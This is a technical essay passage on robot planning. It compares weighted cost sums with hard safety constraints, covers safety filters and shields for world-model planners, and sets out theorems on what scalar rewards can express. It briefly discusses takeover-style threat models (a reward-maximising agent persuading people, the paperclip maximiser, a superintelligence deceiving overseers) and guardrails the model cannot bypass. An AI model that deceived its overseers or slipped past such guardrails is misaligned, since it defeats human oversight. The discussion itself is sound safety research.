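The separation mainly helps the search. If both copies agree at the end, they minimise the same weighted sum of prior and costs as before. Liu and colleagues still tune the weight on the costs for each task. A fairly wide range of weights worked for five tasks. In the sixth, where an arm moves among scattered spheres, halving the full weight gave a greater number of valid plans, which were also closer to the prior.

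### What no set of weights can reach

Tuning the weights doesn't always help, even when the costs share a scale and someone knows exactly what they want. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, each with a cost for lateness and a cost for disturbing people.

| Route | Lateness | Disturbance | Equal-weight sum | Larger cost | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the ward | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
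| Around the building | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Along the side corridor | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 72 |

Many people would choose the side corridor, which is only moderately bad in both respects, but no weighted sum gives it the lowest total. Let lateness have weight w and disturbance 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. The corridor's total is 6, and the other two routes have totals of 10(1 − w) and 10w. The smaller of these two is never above 5, so at least one of the other routes always has a lower total than the corridor. Multiplying both weights by the same positive factor doesn't change the order of the totals.

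On a graph of the two costs, the straight line between the extreme routes passes through (5, 5), and the corridor lies above it at (6, 6). A weighted sum can select an option only if a straight line can be drawn through it with every other option on or above the line. If the corridor's costs were (4, 4), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

The weighted sum has a reasonable defence here. A robot that chooses between the ward and the long way round by tossing a coin has an average cost of 5 for lateness and 5 for disturbance, both lower than the corridor's. Rejecting the corridor is therefore correct if only averages over many deliveries matter, but not if every delivery should be tolerable for the people involved, since a good average can include individual deliveries they object to.

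A planner can still combine the two costs into a single number and choose the corridor if it minimises the sum of their squares or the larger of the two, which is 6 for the corridor and 10 for each of the others. Gradient-based planners can use log(e^(c₁) + e^(c₂)), which smoothly approximates the larger cost and gives about 6.7 for the corridor and 10 for each of the others. The problem therefore comes from adding the costs linearly. For idealised energies that are either 0 or C, the maximum represents "and" as well as the sum does. The maximum and the sum give different answers only when no plan can satisfy every requirement, and then choosing between them is a judgement about fairness between requirements.

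Taking the maximum still requires the costs to be on a common scale. If the lateness network's outputs happened to be twice as large, the routes would have costs of (0, 10), (20, 0) and (12, 6). Their larger costs would be 10, 20 and 12, so the robot would go through the ward.

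## The view that safety limits should be kept out of the sum

A planner that minimises the larger of two costs can still trade one for the other. When the delivery robot takes the side corridor instead of going round the building, it disturbs people more but arrives earlier. Most people would accept that trade if the disturbance is a bit of noise, but they would not let the robot knock a patient over, however much time it saved. Many roboticists therefore treat serious harm as a constraint. The planner discards every plan that breaks the limit, then chooses the remaining plan with the lowest task cost.

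A weight sets how much progress a unit of harm is worth, and the designer has to get it right for every task the robot will receive. A limit is often easier to write, because people can agree that an outcome is unacceptable without knowing the task. A limit also protects people who gain nothing from the task, such as a patient in the corridor who is not waiting for the delivery.

### How large a penalty has to be

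The cart keeps the fire door at position 2 clear only if the penalty w for stopping there exceeds 3. If somebody marks the delivery as urgent and multiplies the goal cost by ten, the plan that stops at the door costs 10 + w and the plan that jumps over it costs 40, so w must now exceed 30.

The threshold also grows with the number of steps left. Suppose the cart is at position 1 and can move only one unit per step, so it can't jump over position 2. Waiting at position 1 costs 4 per step. Crossing costs 1 + w once and nothing afterwards. With N steps left, the cart crosses whenever w is below 4N − 1, which is 7 for two steps and 399 for a hundred. A penalty that works in short trials can therefore fail on a long shift, whereas a constraint would keep the cart at position 1 for any N.

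A finite penalty gives the same result as a constraint if a safe plan exists and w is larger than anything an unsafe plan could save. The designer therefore needs an upper bound on this saving. That bound depends on the task's weight, the time available and how good the planner is at finding shortcuts.

When a violation can be large or small, the shape of the penalty matters too. Let the cart's final position x be any real number, with a task cost of (x − 3)² and the limit x ≤ 2. A penalty of w times the overshoot holds the cart at exactly 2 once w reaches 2. A penalty of w times the squared overshoot puts the minimum at

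$$x^* = \frac{3 + 2w}{1 + w}$$

which is 2.1 at w = 9, 2.01 at w = 99, and never quite 2. The squared penalty has no kink at the limit, which suits gradient-based planning, but this also makes the first small step over the limit almost free.

Expected penalties also shrink as violations become less likely. If a collision has a penalty of 100 and a shortcut has a 1% chance of causing one, the expected penalty is only 1, so the planner takes the shortcut if it saves more than that.

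### The dispute over scalar rewards

The same disagreement exists in reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of costs. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". The reward is a single number, but they say it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. They regard learning with several objectives as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem of maximising a single reward also covers the special cases.

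Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the reverse is true. A single reward is a vector with one component, so methods for vectors can also handle single rewards, but not the other way around. They point out that linear weights miss some good compromises, as with the side corridor, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order, in which the planner compares plans by harm first and uses the task cost only to break ties.

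For a short list of plans, a large enough weight on harm reproduces a lexicographic order. But when harm varies continuously, no finite weight works in every case. If one plan does 0.001 units less harm than another but has a cost 1 higher, the weight must exceed 1,000 for the less harmful plan to win. If the difference in harm is a millionth of a unit, the weight must exceed a million.

The two papers partly address different claims. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward, and they distinguish it from the older claim that rewards can express every goal. The lexicographic example counts against the older claim, but an agent could still become highly intelligent by maximising a reward that leaves out most of what people want.

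The safety objection is based on that possibility. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a corporation. They present this as evidence that intelligence can emerge from almost any reward. Vamplew and colleagues compare the agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make paperclips. If almost any reward can produce a capable agent, an agent's capability is not evidence that its reward was good.

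Vamplew and colleagues propose that agents keep their objectives separate and apply a utility function to all of them when choosing. An overseer could then see how the agent traded one objective against another and change that trade-off without retraining the agent. The agent could also recognise an unfamiliar trade-off. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, so the system asks a person or shuts down. They concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers.

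This proposal is weaker than a constraint, because a utility function also outputs one number and rules out trading safety for other goals only if someone chooses a function that does so. But people can see that choice, which they can't when the reward is already summed.

### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process gives harm its own total and its own limit:

$$\min_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

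Here π is a policy, J its expected total task cost, J_c its expected total harm and d the harm budget. A common way to learn such a policy is to minimise J + λ(J_c − d), where λ is a weight on harm that the algorithm raises when J_c is above d and lowers when it is below. For the cart with a budget of zero, λ would climb past 3, or past 30 for the urgent delivery, without anyone having to calculate the threshold. Once training ends, λ stops changing and is an ordinary fixed weight.

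Even the correct λ can fail to produce the right policy. Suppose a robot must take a quiet route on at least half of its trips, and the quiet route costs 1 more. The robot never takes it if λ is below 1 and always takes it if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of routes has the same total, so minimising the total doesn't single out the best policy, which is to take the quiet route half the time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an equivalent example and notes that some constrained tasks have no equivalent single reward on the same states and actions. It also criticises a common learning scheme that changes λ slowly and the policy quickly. In its simulation, this scheme made the policy swing between the two extremes, whereas learning converged when λ changed quickly and the policy slowly.

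A budget still allows some harm to be traded for progress. With d = 25, a policy may cause up to 25 units of harm per episode on average, and it will do so if that helps it make progress. Only a budget at or near zero fits the view that no amount of progress justifies harm.

World-model planners can apply a budget during search. The constrained cross-entropy method samples action sequences, discards those whose predicted harm is over budget, and picks the remaining one with the highest reward. SafeDreamer, a world-model agent from 2024, plans this way. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) found the budget hard to set in their own world model. When it was too low, the agent hardly explored and so learned little, but raising it made violations increase steeply. The period the budget covers also matters, since a budget of 1 for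 each three-step plan would still allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

Their agent, SPOWL, sets the harm limit automatically. It trains a cautious policy alongside the planner and uses that policy's average predicted harm as the limit, which tightens as the policy improves. The planner keeps only sequences that are at least as safe as this average and earn at least as much reward. The table compares SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores harm, on four tasks from a standard simulated benchmark. Each cell shows reward, then harm per episode.

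| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point robot, Goal1 | 27.5, 52.3 | 12.0, 10.3 | 26.9, 1.5 |
| Point robot, Goal2 | 27.4, 179.0 | 5.2, 0 | 13.7, 4.8 |
| Car, Goal1 | 34.8, 51.2 | 6.6, 0 | 31.3, 1.0 |
| Point robot, Button1 | 33.4, 103.3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 10.0, 5.4 |

Compared with TD-MPC2, SPOWL removed nearly all the harm but earned 10% less reward in the car task and 70% less in the button task. A designer using a fixed weight would have had to anticipate that difference. SafeDreamer's figures may understate its performance, because all the agents received sensor readings here, whereas earlier tests of SafeDreamer used images.

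### A barrier is also a number

A limit on total harm is a poor fit for hazards that an agent must see coming. A car two metres from a wall has done no damage yet, but it may already be going too fast to stop. A safety value function handles this by scoring the worst moment of the future instead of the total. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\, l(z),\; \max_a V(z') \right\}$$

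The margin l(z) is positive in a safe state and negative in a failure state, and z′ is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin the agent will have if it acts as safely as it can from now on.

Suppose a car moves at 3 metres per step and can reduce its speed by 1 before each move. Under full braking it travels 2 metres, then 1, then stops, for a total of 3 metres. If it starts 5 metres from the wall, its smallest margin is 2, so V = 2. If it starts 2 metres away, V = −1 and a crash is unavoidable, although the current margin is 2. A safety filter lets the task planner's action through if V stays above a threshold, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

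Control engineers use a function similar to V, called a barrier, which the controller must keep from falling below zero. Some designs combine it with a goal function. V and the barrier each output a single number, so keeping safety out of the sum is compatible with using scalars. The important differences from a summed cost are that a large margin later can't make up for a negative one now, and that progress on the task doesn't enter V.

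The classical calculation needs equations for the robot and its surroundings, and nobody has these for some things, such as spilled liquids. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) replaces the equations with a world model. It gets the margin from a classifier trained on labelled observations and the transitions from the world model's imagined futures. The latent in its experiments has 544 dimensions, far too many to compute V exactly, so it approximates V with reinforcement learning. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user set the limit at run time with a picture of the state to avoid, just as other planners take a picture of the goal.

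### Shielding a joint-embedding planner

A shield sits between the planner and the motors and replaces unsafe actions. It can check actions from any source, including the fast mode in LeCun's design, where a policy chooses actions without evaluating the cost.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with a joint-embedding model. The task is to park a car, or a tractor with a trailer, using images from above. The vehicle must not hit anything or leave the area, and the trailer must not jackknife (fold up against the tractor). LeWorldModel, frozen after training, predicts the latents that would follow a candidate plan. One small network translates these into positions and headings, and another marks unsafe areas in the current image. The shield can then check the limits in metres and degrees, units that people can use to state them.

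The predicted path may be wrong, so the shield checks a tube of possible paths around it. To set the tube's width, Kim and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 recorded trajectories held out of training. For each trajectory, they scaled the error at every step by the typical error for that step and recorded the largest scaled error. They then took the 951st smallest of these 1,000 values. A new trajectory drawn in the same way has at least a 95% chance of staying inside its tube at every step. This technique, called conformal prediction, requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

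The shield starts from a plan to brake that has already passed the check. It tests the candidate's first action followed by braking, then the first two actions followed by braking, and so on. When a version fails, the shield keeps the last one that passed. This turns an unsafe candidate into a safe beginning followed by a stop, which the search can still use. The planner then averages the candidates, and the shield checks the average too, since an average of safe routes can be unsafe.

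Each vehicle and setting had 96 trials. The table shows the share in which the vehicle parked successfully.

| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned clearance with a large penalty | 29% | 35% | 57% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75% | 60% | 84% |
| JEPA-Shield without the tubes | 78% | 73% | 98% |
| JEPA-Shield | 84% | 82% | 99% |

The full system broke no limits in the 288 trials. The planner in the first row, which predicts clearance from the latents and adds a large finite penalty when the predicted clearance is negative, broke a limit in 37%, 42% and 13% of trials in the three settings. Without the tubes, the full system broke limits in the first two settings.

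The planner with the penalty also has worse predictions, so comparing it with the shielded planner doesn't isolate the effect of shielding. With the better predictions and no shield, 34% of the trailer trials were still unsafe, so prediction alone doesn't explain the improvement. Kim and colleagues didn't test a large penalty applied to the calibrated tubes, which would show how much of the benefit comes from refusing to trade safety against other costs.

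With the shield, successes on the trailer task rose from 60% to 82%, unsafe trials fell from 34% to zero, and trials that ended safely but without parking rose from 5% to 18%. A crash ends a trial, so preventing one often leaves time to park.

No violations in 288 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%. The formal guarantee is also narrower than the result, covering only errors in predicted motion, at intervals of 0.2 seconds, for a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning. It assumes that the obstacle map errs on the side of caution and that nothing else moves. The recorded trajectories came from ordinary driving, but the planner picks from hundreds of candidate plans, and the errors may be larger for the plan it picks.

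### Limits that are impossible or too strict

A constraint gives no guidance when every available plan breaks it. JEPA-Shield reports a failure if even its initial braking plan doesn't pass the check. SPOWL falls back on its cautious policy, which may also exceed any sensible limit. Even stopping, which is a good backup in a car park, is a bad one on a level crossing. Vamplew and colleagues add that if the parrot flies straight into the production line, there may be no time for a safe shutdown. Somebody then still has to decide which harm is smaller, and this requires an exchange rate between harms, though not necessarily between harm and progress.

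Excessive caution is more common. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, explain how a latent can make it unavoidable. They group similar latents and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to stop the hazard. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions in cells that contain a hazard, and prove that such a filter must refuse at least this share of safe actions to block every recorded hazard. A trained filter can accept some actions in a cell and refuse others, so it may refuse fewer safe actions.

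In an experiment by Mootz and colleagues, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. A filter checks each action and brakes instead if it predicts contact with a wall or the block. They compared three filters: one on the world model's own latent, one on a latent trained for prediction and safety together, and one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazards.

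| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| Trained jointly | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder cut these to 6% and 1% without reducing the share of goals reached. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they show that how conservative a filter is can depend on its latent rather than on the limit itself.

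Choosing how much to tolerate, here 2%, still means trading progress for safety. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the figure to 0.2%, the filter with the separate encoder refused 28% of safe actions instead of 16%, and the filter on the world model's latent refused 67% instead of 30%. But whoever sets the figure does so in advance, and marking a delivery as urgent doesn't change it.

### Hazards the model leaves out

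The 2% was an average over all hazards. Among hazards caused by the block, the filter on the world model's latent accepted 15%, and the one with the separate encoder accepted 3%. Mootz and colleagues then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The first filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the second classified both correctly in 86% of pairs. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had discarded it, so no threshold or classifier on that latent could recover it.

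In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate errors in a model's predictions from errors in how the planner scores them. They note that a planner may find no violations in its model's predictions and still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path and selects it.

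Harm that a model omits is much harder to correct for than harm it underestimates. Suppose an action's true harm is 1 and the model predicts 0.2. The cart's penalty weight then has to exceed 15 instead of 3, and a limit of 0.5 misses the action, but a stricter limit of 0.1 catches it. If the model predicts 0, the penalty is 0 at any weight and the action passes every limit. Latyshev and colleagues saw the effects of underestimation in SPOWL, which averages several estimates of future harm. When they used the lowest estimate instead, the agent underestimated harm and its violations became dangerous. Using the highest made it overestimate harm and perform worse.

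The tubes in JEPA-Shield likewise protect against a slightly wrong path, but not against an obstacle missing from the map. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in situations its training data covers poorly. A latent filter relies on the model's predictions both in training and in operation, so it can approve an unsafe action because the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome.

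Designers can also leave a hazard uncovered by never writing a limit for it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, want safety checks separate from the main model that it cannot bypass. They reject relying on safety training inside the model, because nothing would then stop an unsafe action when that training fails. But they acknowledge that a filter for physical limits can't infer when handing somebody a knife is dangerous. The danger depends on who is taking the knife and how, so the handover can be dangerous even if the robot stays within every limit on force and distance.

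## When preferences can be written as a single number

A planner that minimises an energy can serve a person's preferences only if some energy ranks the options in the same order as the person does. The dispute over safety limits is partly about whether such an energy exists. Mathematicians and economists worked out the conditions under which one exists for outcomes and gambles in the 1940s and 1950s, and reinforcement learning researchers have recently extended them to behaviour over time. The conditions become stricter from outcomes to gambles, and again from gambles to behaviour over time.

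### Ranking certain outcomes

Suppose a person compares outcomes that the planner can bring about for certain. An energy E represents the person's preferences if E(a) < E(b) exactly when the person prefers a to b. Such an energy exists only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

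For a finite list of outcomes, these two conditions are enough to write the preferences as a single number. Each outcome's energy can be the number of outcomes the person likes better than it. The favourite then has energy 0, and equally good outcomes have equal energies.

Completeness and transitivity aren't sufficient on a continuum. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, in ordinary spaces of real numbers, a complete and transitive ranking can be represented by a continuous energy function if it also meets a continuity condition. The condition requires that if every outcome in a sequence is at least as good as a given outcome b, and the sequence approaches a limit, then the limit is also at least as good as b. The same must hold for outcomes no better than b.

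The lexicographic preference "safety first, then speed" breaks this condition. Let b be an outcome with harm 0.5 that takes 10 minutes. Outcomes that take an hour but have harm 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on are all better than b, because they do less harm. Their limit, which has harm 0.5 and takes an hour, is worse than b, because it does the same harm and takes longer.

That rules out a continuous energy, and a short argument rules out all the others. Let harm h and time t each range from 0 to 1. For any two levels of harm h < h′, an energy for this rule would have to satisfy

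$$E(h, 0) < E(h, 1) < E(h', 0) < E(h', 1)$$

Each level of harm therefore has its own interval of energies, and no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level has a different fraction in its interval. We can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the levels of harm between 0 and 1, which form a larger infinity. There are too few fractions for every level to have its own, so no such energy exists.

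The argument needs a continuum of harm levels. If harm is a whole number n of collisions, then E = n + t/(1 + t) represents the rule exactly for any time t, because the fraction stays below 1 and so can never outweigh a collision. A computer also stores harm with a limited number of digits, so the impossibility matters little in practice when outcomes are certain.

### Ranking gambles

The collision energy puts safety strictly first when outcomes are certain, but not when they are uncertain and the planner minimises average energy. Suppose a slow plan takes 60 minutes and never causes a collision, so its energy is about 0.98. A fast plan takes 1 minute and causes one collision with probability p, so its average energy is 0.5 + p. The planner chooses the fast plan whenever p is below 48%.

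An average ranks gambles correctly only if the person's preferences satisfy four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity, in a different sense from Debreu's, means that if a is better than b and b is better than c, some gamble between a and c is exactly as good as b.

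When all four axioms hold, there is an energy whose average ranks every gamble correctly, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. It therefore contains more information than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have energies 0, 3 and 5, where lower is better. An even gamble between the best and the worst averages 2.5, so it is preferred to the middle outcome. Squaring the energies keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the gamble now averages 12.5 and is worse than the middle outcome, which has energy 9. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and two reward functions mean the same thing when they express the same preferences.

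A "safety first" preference violates the continuity axiom even when there are only a few possible outcomes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. Suppose a person prefers a fast safe plan to a slow safe one. Adding any chance of the unsafe outcome to the fast plan, even one in a billion, makes them prefer the slow plan, so no probability leaves them indifferent between the two.

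In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can still be represented, but by a list of numbers compared in order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when there is a single kind of unsafe outcome, and they extend this result to sequences of decisions. The planner first compares the chance of staying safe and, if the chances are equal, compares the average ordinary utility.

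Few people would want a robot to apply this rule literally. Nearly every movement carries some risk, and two plans rarely carry exactly the same amount, so the ordinary cost would almost never affect the choice. If the estimated chances of harm are 0.00010 and 0.00011, the robot must take the safer plan even if that plan takes a year. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the rule suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon. They also accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

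### When rewards add up over time

Planners usually score behaviour step by step and add up the scores. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Silver and colleagues distinguish this older claim from their own.

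Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, determine exactly when it is true. They start from preferences over gambles between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good from some length onwards. The four axioms then give a utility u for whole histories. But reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and this requires a fifth axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It concerns two gambles on a step t and two possible futures, A and B. In the first gamble, the person goes through t and then A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise gets B without t. The second gamble swaps A and B. The person must be indifferent between the two gambles. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step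 to step. If t·A stands for step t followed by A, the axiom in terms of utilities becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr)$$

So going through step t first can shrink the differences in utility between possible futures, but it must shrink them all by the same factor and cannot reverse any. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of the step alone. Repeating this for each later step gives the discounted sum of rewards.

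Conversely, every Markov reward produces preferences that satisfy all five axioms, so the reward hypothesis is true for exactly these preferences. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean, a computer proof checker. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) derived a similar form by assuming that past events don't affect preferences about the future, and noted that a plain sum without discounting needs a stronger assumption.

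The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary attitudes. Suppose a person hardly minds if a robot bumps into the furniture once but objects more strongly each time, so that n bumps have a total cost of n². Before any bumps, one more bump adds 1 to the total and two more add 4. After one bump, these differences are 3 and 8. The first has tripled and the second has doubled, so no single γ fits both.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

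Preferences can also fail the fifth axiom by reversing. Suppose a security robot alternates between two rooms and can leave the lamp on or off in each. Its owner wants exactly one room lit and doesn't mind which. The state records only which room the robot is in, and the robot's choices don't affect where it goes next. The value V of a policy, its expected total reward, is then the sum of what it earns in each room, which gives

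$$V(\text{on},\text{off}) + V(\text{off},\text{on}) = V(\text{on},\text{on}) + V(\text{off},\text{off})$$

If both acceptable policies had a higher value than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express the owner's wish.

This is a simple version of a two-state example that Abel, Dabney and colleagues give in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They prove that when a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, there are some tasks and environments for which no Markov reward can express the task. The same is true when the task is a partial ranking of policies or of trajectories. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

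In another example, the designer accepts only one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues answer that the two policies produce identical histories, so a preference between them isn't about outcomes. That seems right, and an agent loses nothing by ignoring such a preference. The lamp example is more serious because the owner's wish is about outcomes and easy to understand.

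Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a reward exists for a given task and environment. For each policy, it computes the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of rewards weighted by these visits, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. The algorithm looks for rewards that give every acceptable policy the same value v, and at most v − ε to every unacceptable policy one action away from an acceptable one. It maximizes ε by linear programming, which runs in polynomial time. If the largest ε is positive, it returns the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that none exist. In the lamp example, the equation above gives 2v ≤ 2v − 2ε, so ε can't be positive.

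The algorithm needs complete knowledge of the environment and must be free to use any real number as a reward. If rewards are limited to a finite set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard. The algorithm was also tested on batches of 200 random tasks in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, no reward function could express some of the tasks. The share of tasks that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other.

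Another theorem is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that suits all of them. This matters for a robot that will work in many buildings.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state, a designer can find a reward that makes it optimal. They want a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. The same concern applies to a planner that stops at a local minimum.

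For tasks with several objectives, they prove that if any Markov reward gives the right ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards gives it too. Except in trivial cases, Markov rewards therefore cannot express lexicographic rules, rules that maximise the worst-performing objective, rules that count how many targets the agent meets, or rules that pursue one objective only after another has reached a threshold. The delivery robot could choose the side corridor by minimising the larger of its two costs, and for a single trip that larger cost is a valid scalar. But if lateness and disturbance build up over many steps, no per-step reward reproduces the rule.

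Risk aversion poses a similar problem. Many people would take a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total reward. With the square root, the certain option is worth about 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order and share a discount factor of at least 0.5, their totals differ only in their zero point and unit of measurement. So no per-step reward adds up to the square root of another reward's total, and the other standard formulas for risk aversion can't be written as per-step rewards either. A designer can get around this in an environment where the agent never returns to a state, but must know the environment in detail, and the reward won't carry over to another environment.

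Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always remain able to return to its starting point. Whether a state satisfies this requirement depends on the environment, because a one-way door could block the robot's return. They prove that every modal task has a suitable reward in each particular environment, but that no ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task depends on the environment only trivially.

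They consider the separate rewards unsatisfactory because writing them requires a model of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. This objection is weaker for an agent with a world model, because its cost function can use the model to check whether a way back exists, as safety value functions do when they check whether an agent can still avoid failure. The check is only as reliable as the model, but the designer doesn't have to list the safe states for every building.

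### A limit on average harm

Constraints on average harm break the axioms even for a single decision. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of harm, while action b gives no reward and causes no harm. The average harm may not exceed 0.5. If the agent chooses a with probability p, its average reward and average harm are both p, so the best policy is p = 0.5.

No scalar reward makes this mixture the only optimum, just as none does for the robot that must take a quiet route on half of its trips. Whatever reward each action gets, the expected reward is linear in p, so the best choice is p = 0 or p = 1 unless every mixture is equally good.

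Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to two of the axioms, independence and continuity, and the example violates both. Getting b for certain is better than getting a for certain, because a breaks the limit. By independence, b should still be better when each option is mixed evenly with b. But b mixed with itself is still b, which earns 0, while a mixed with b earns 0.5 within the limit, so the preference reverses. The even mixture of a and b is better than b, and b is better than a, so by continuity some gamble between the even mixture and a should be exactly as good as b. No such gamble exists, because adding any chance of a to the even mixture breaks the limit.

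Lexicographic preferences violate only the continuity axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, as a result, there is always a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, provided later outcomes count for less. A constrained problem may have no such policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that it is NP-hard to determine whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints, even though people may reasonably object to a system choosing at random how to treat them.

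A bonus for randomness can make the mixture the only optimum. If the reward is the original reward minus the harm, both actions score 0. Adding a temperature T times the entropy of the agent's choice then favours p = 0.5, where entropy is highest. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) makes such bonuses consistent with the axioms by applying independence only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own. But the bonus avoids the problem by changing the objective, which is no longer expected reward alone.

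How much the example counts against scalar rewards depends on the kind of harm. For exhaust fumes, an average limit makes sense, and driving on half the days is a sensible policy. But if the harm is an injury to a patient, the robot should not choose at random. The limit should then apply to every occasion, which leaves only b, and a scalar reward can easily select it.

### Putting the history into the reward

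Defenders of the scalar reply that many of these examples only show that the reward lacks information. If the robot remembered whether it had lit the first room, an ordinary reward could tell it what to do in the second. Bowling and colleagues show how far this reply reaches. Once the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give a utility for whole histories, one can define the reward for a new step t after history h as

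$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is the utility of the whole history. In the furniture example, the successive bumps would carry penalties of 1, 3 and 5, for a total of 9. This construction removes the need for the fifth axiom, so it works for the lamp and furniture examples. It doesn't work for "safety first" or a limit on average harm, because these violate continuity or independence, so the utility u doesn't exist.

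The main drawback of a reward that depends on the whole history is the memory it requires. With ten possible steps at each moment, there are 10²⁰ histories of length twenty, and a learner can visit only a tiny fraction of them. Abel and colleagues analyze only Markov rewards partly for this reason.

When a preference depends on the past, designers look for a short summary of the past that contains everything relevant to the preference. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on history through such a summary. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) enlarges the state instead. Abel and Ho point out that related methods can express goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

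Summaries also have drawbacks. Reward machines, which track progress through a task with a finite set of internal states, generally can't express tasks that require counting, according to *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025). A reward that can depend on the whole trajectory doesn't have this limit, but *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) finds that this overcomplicates the calculation. To handle constraints, the state can include a budget. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, this makes each planning update as hard as the knapsack problem, the NP-hard problem of packing the most value into a limited space, so the paper uses an approximation.

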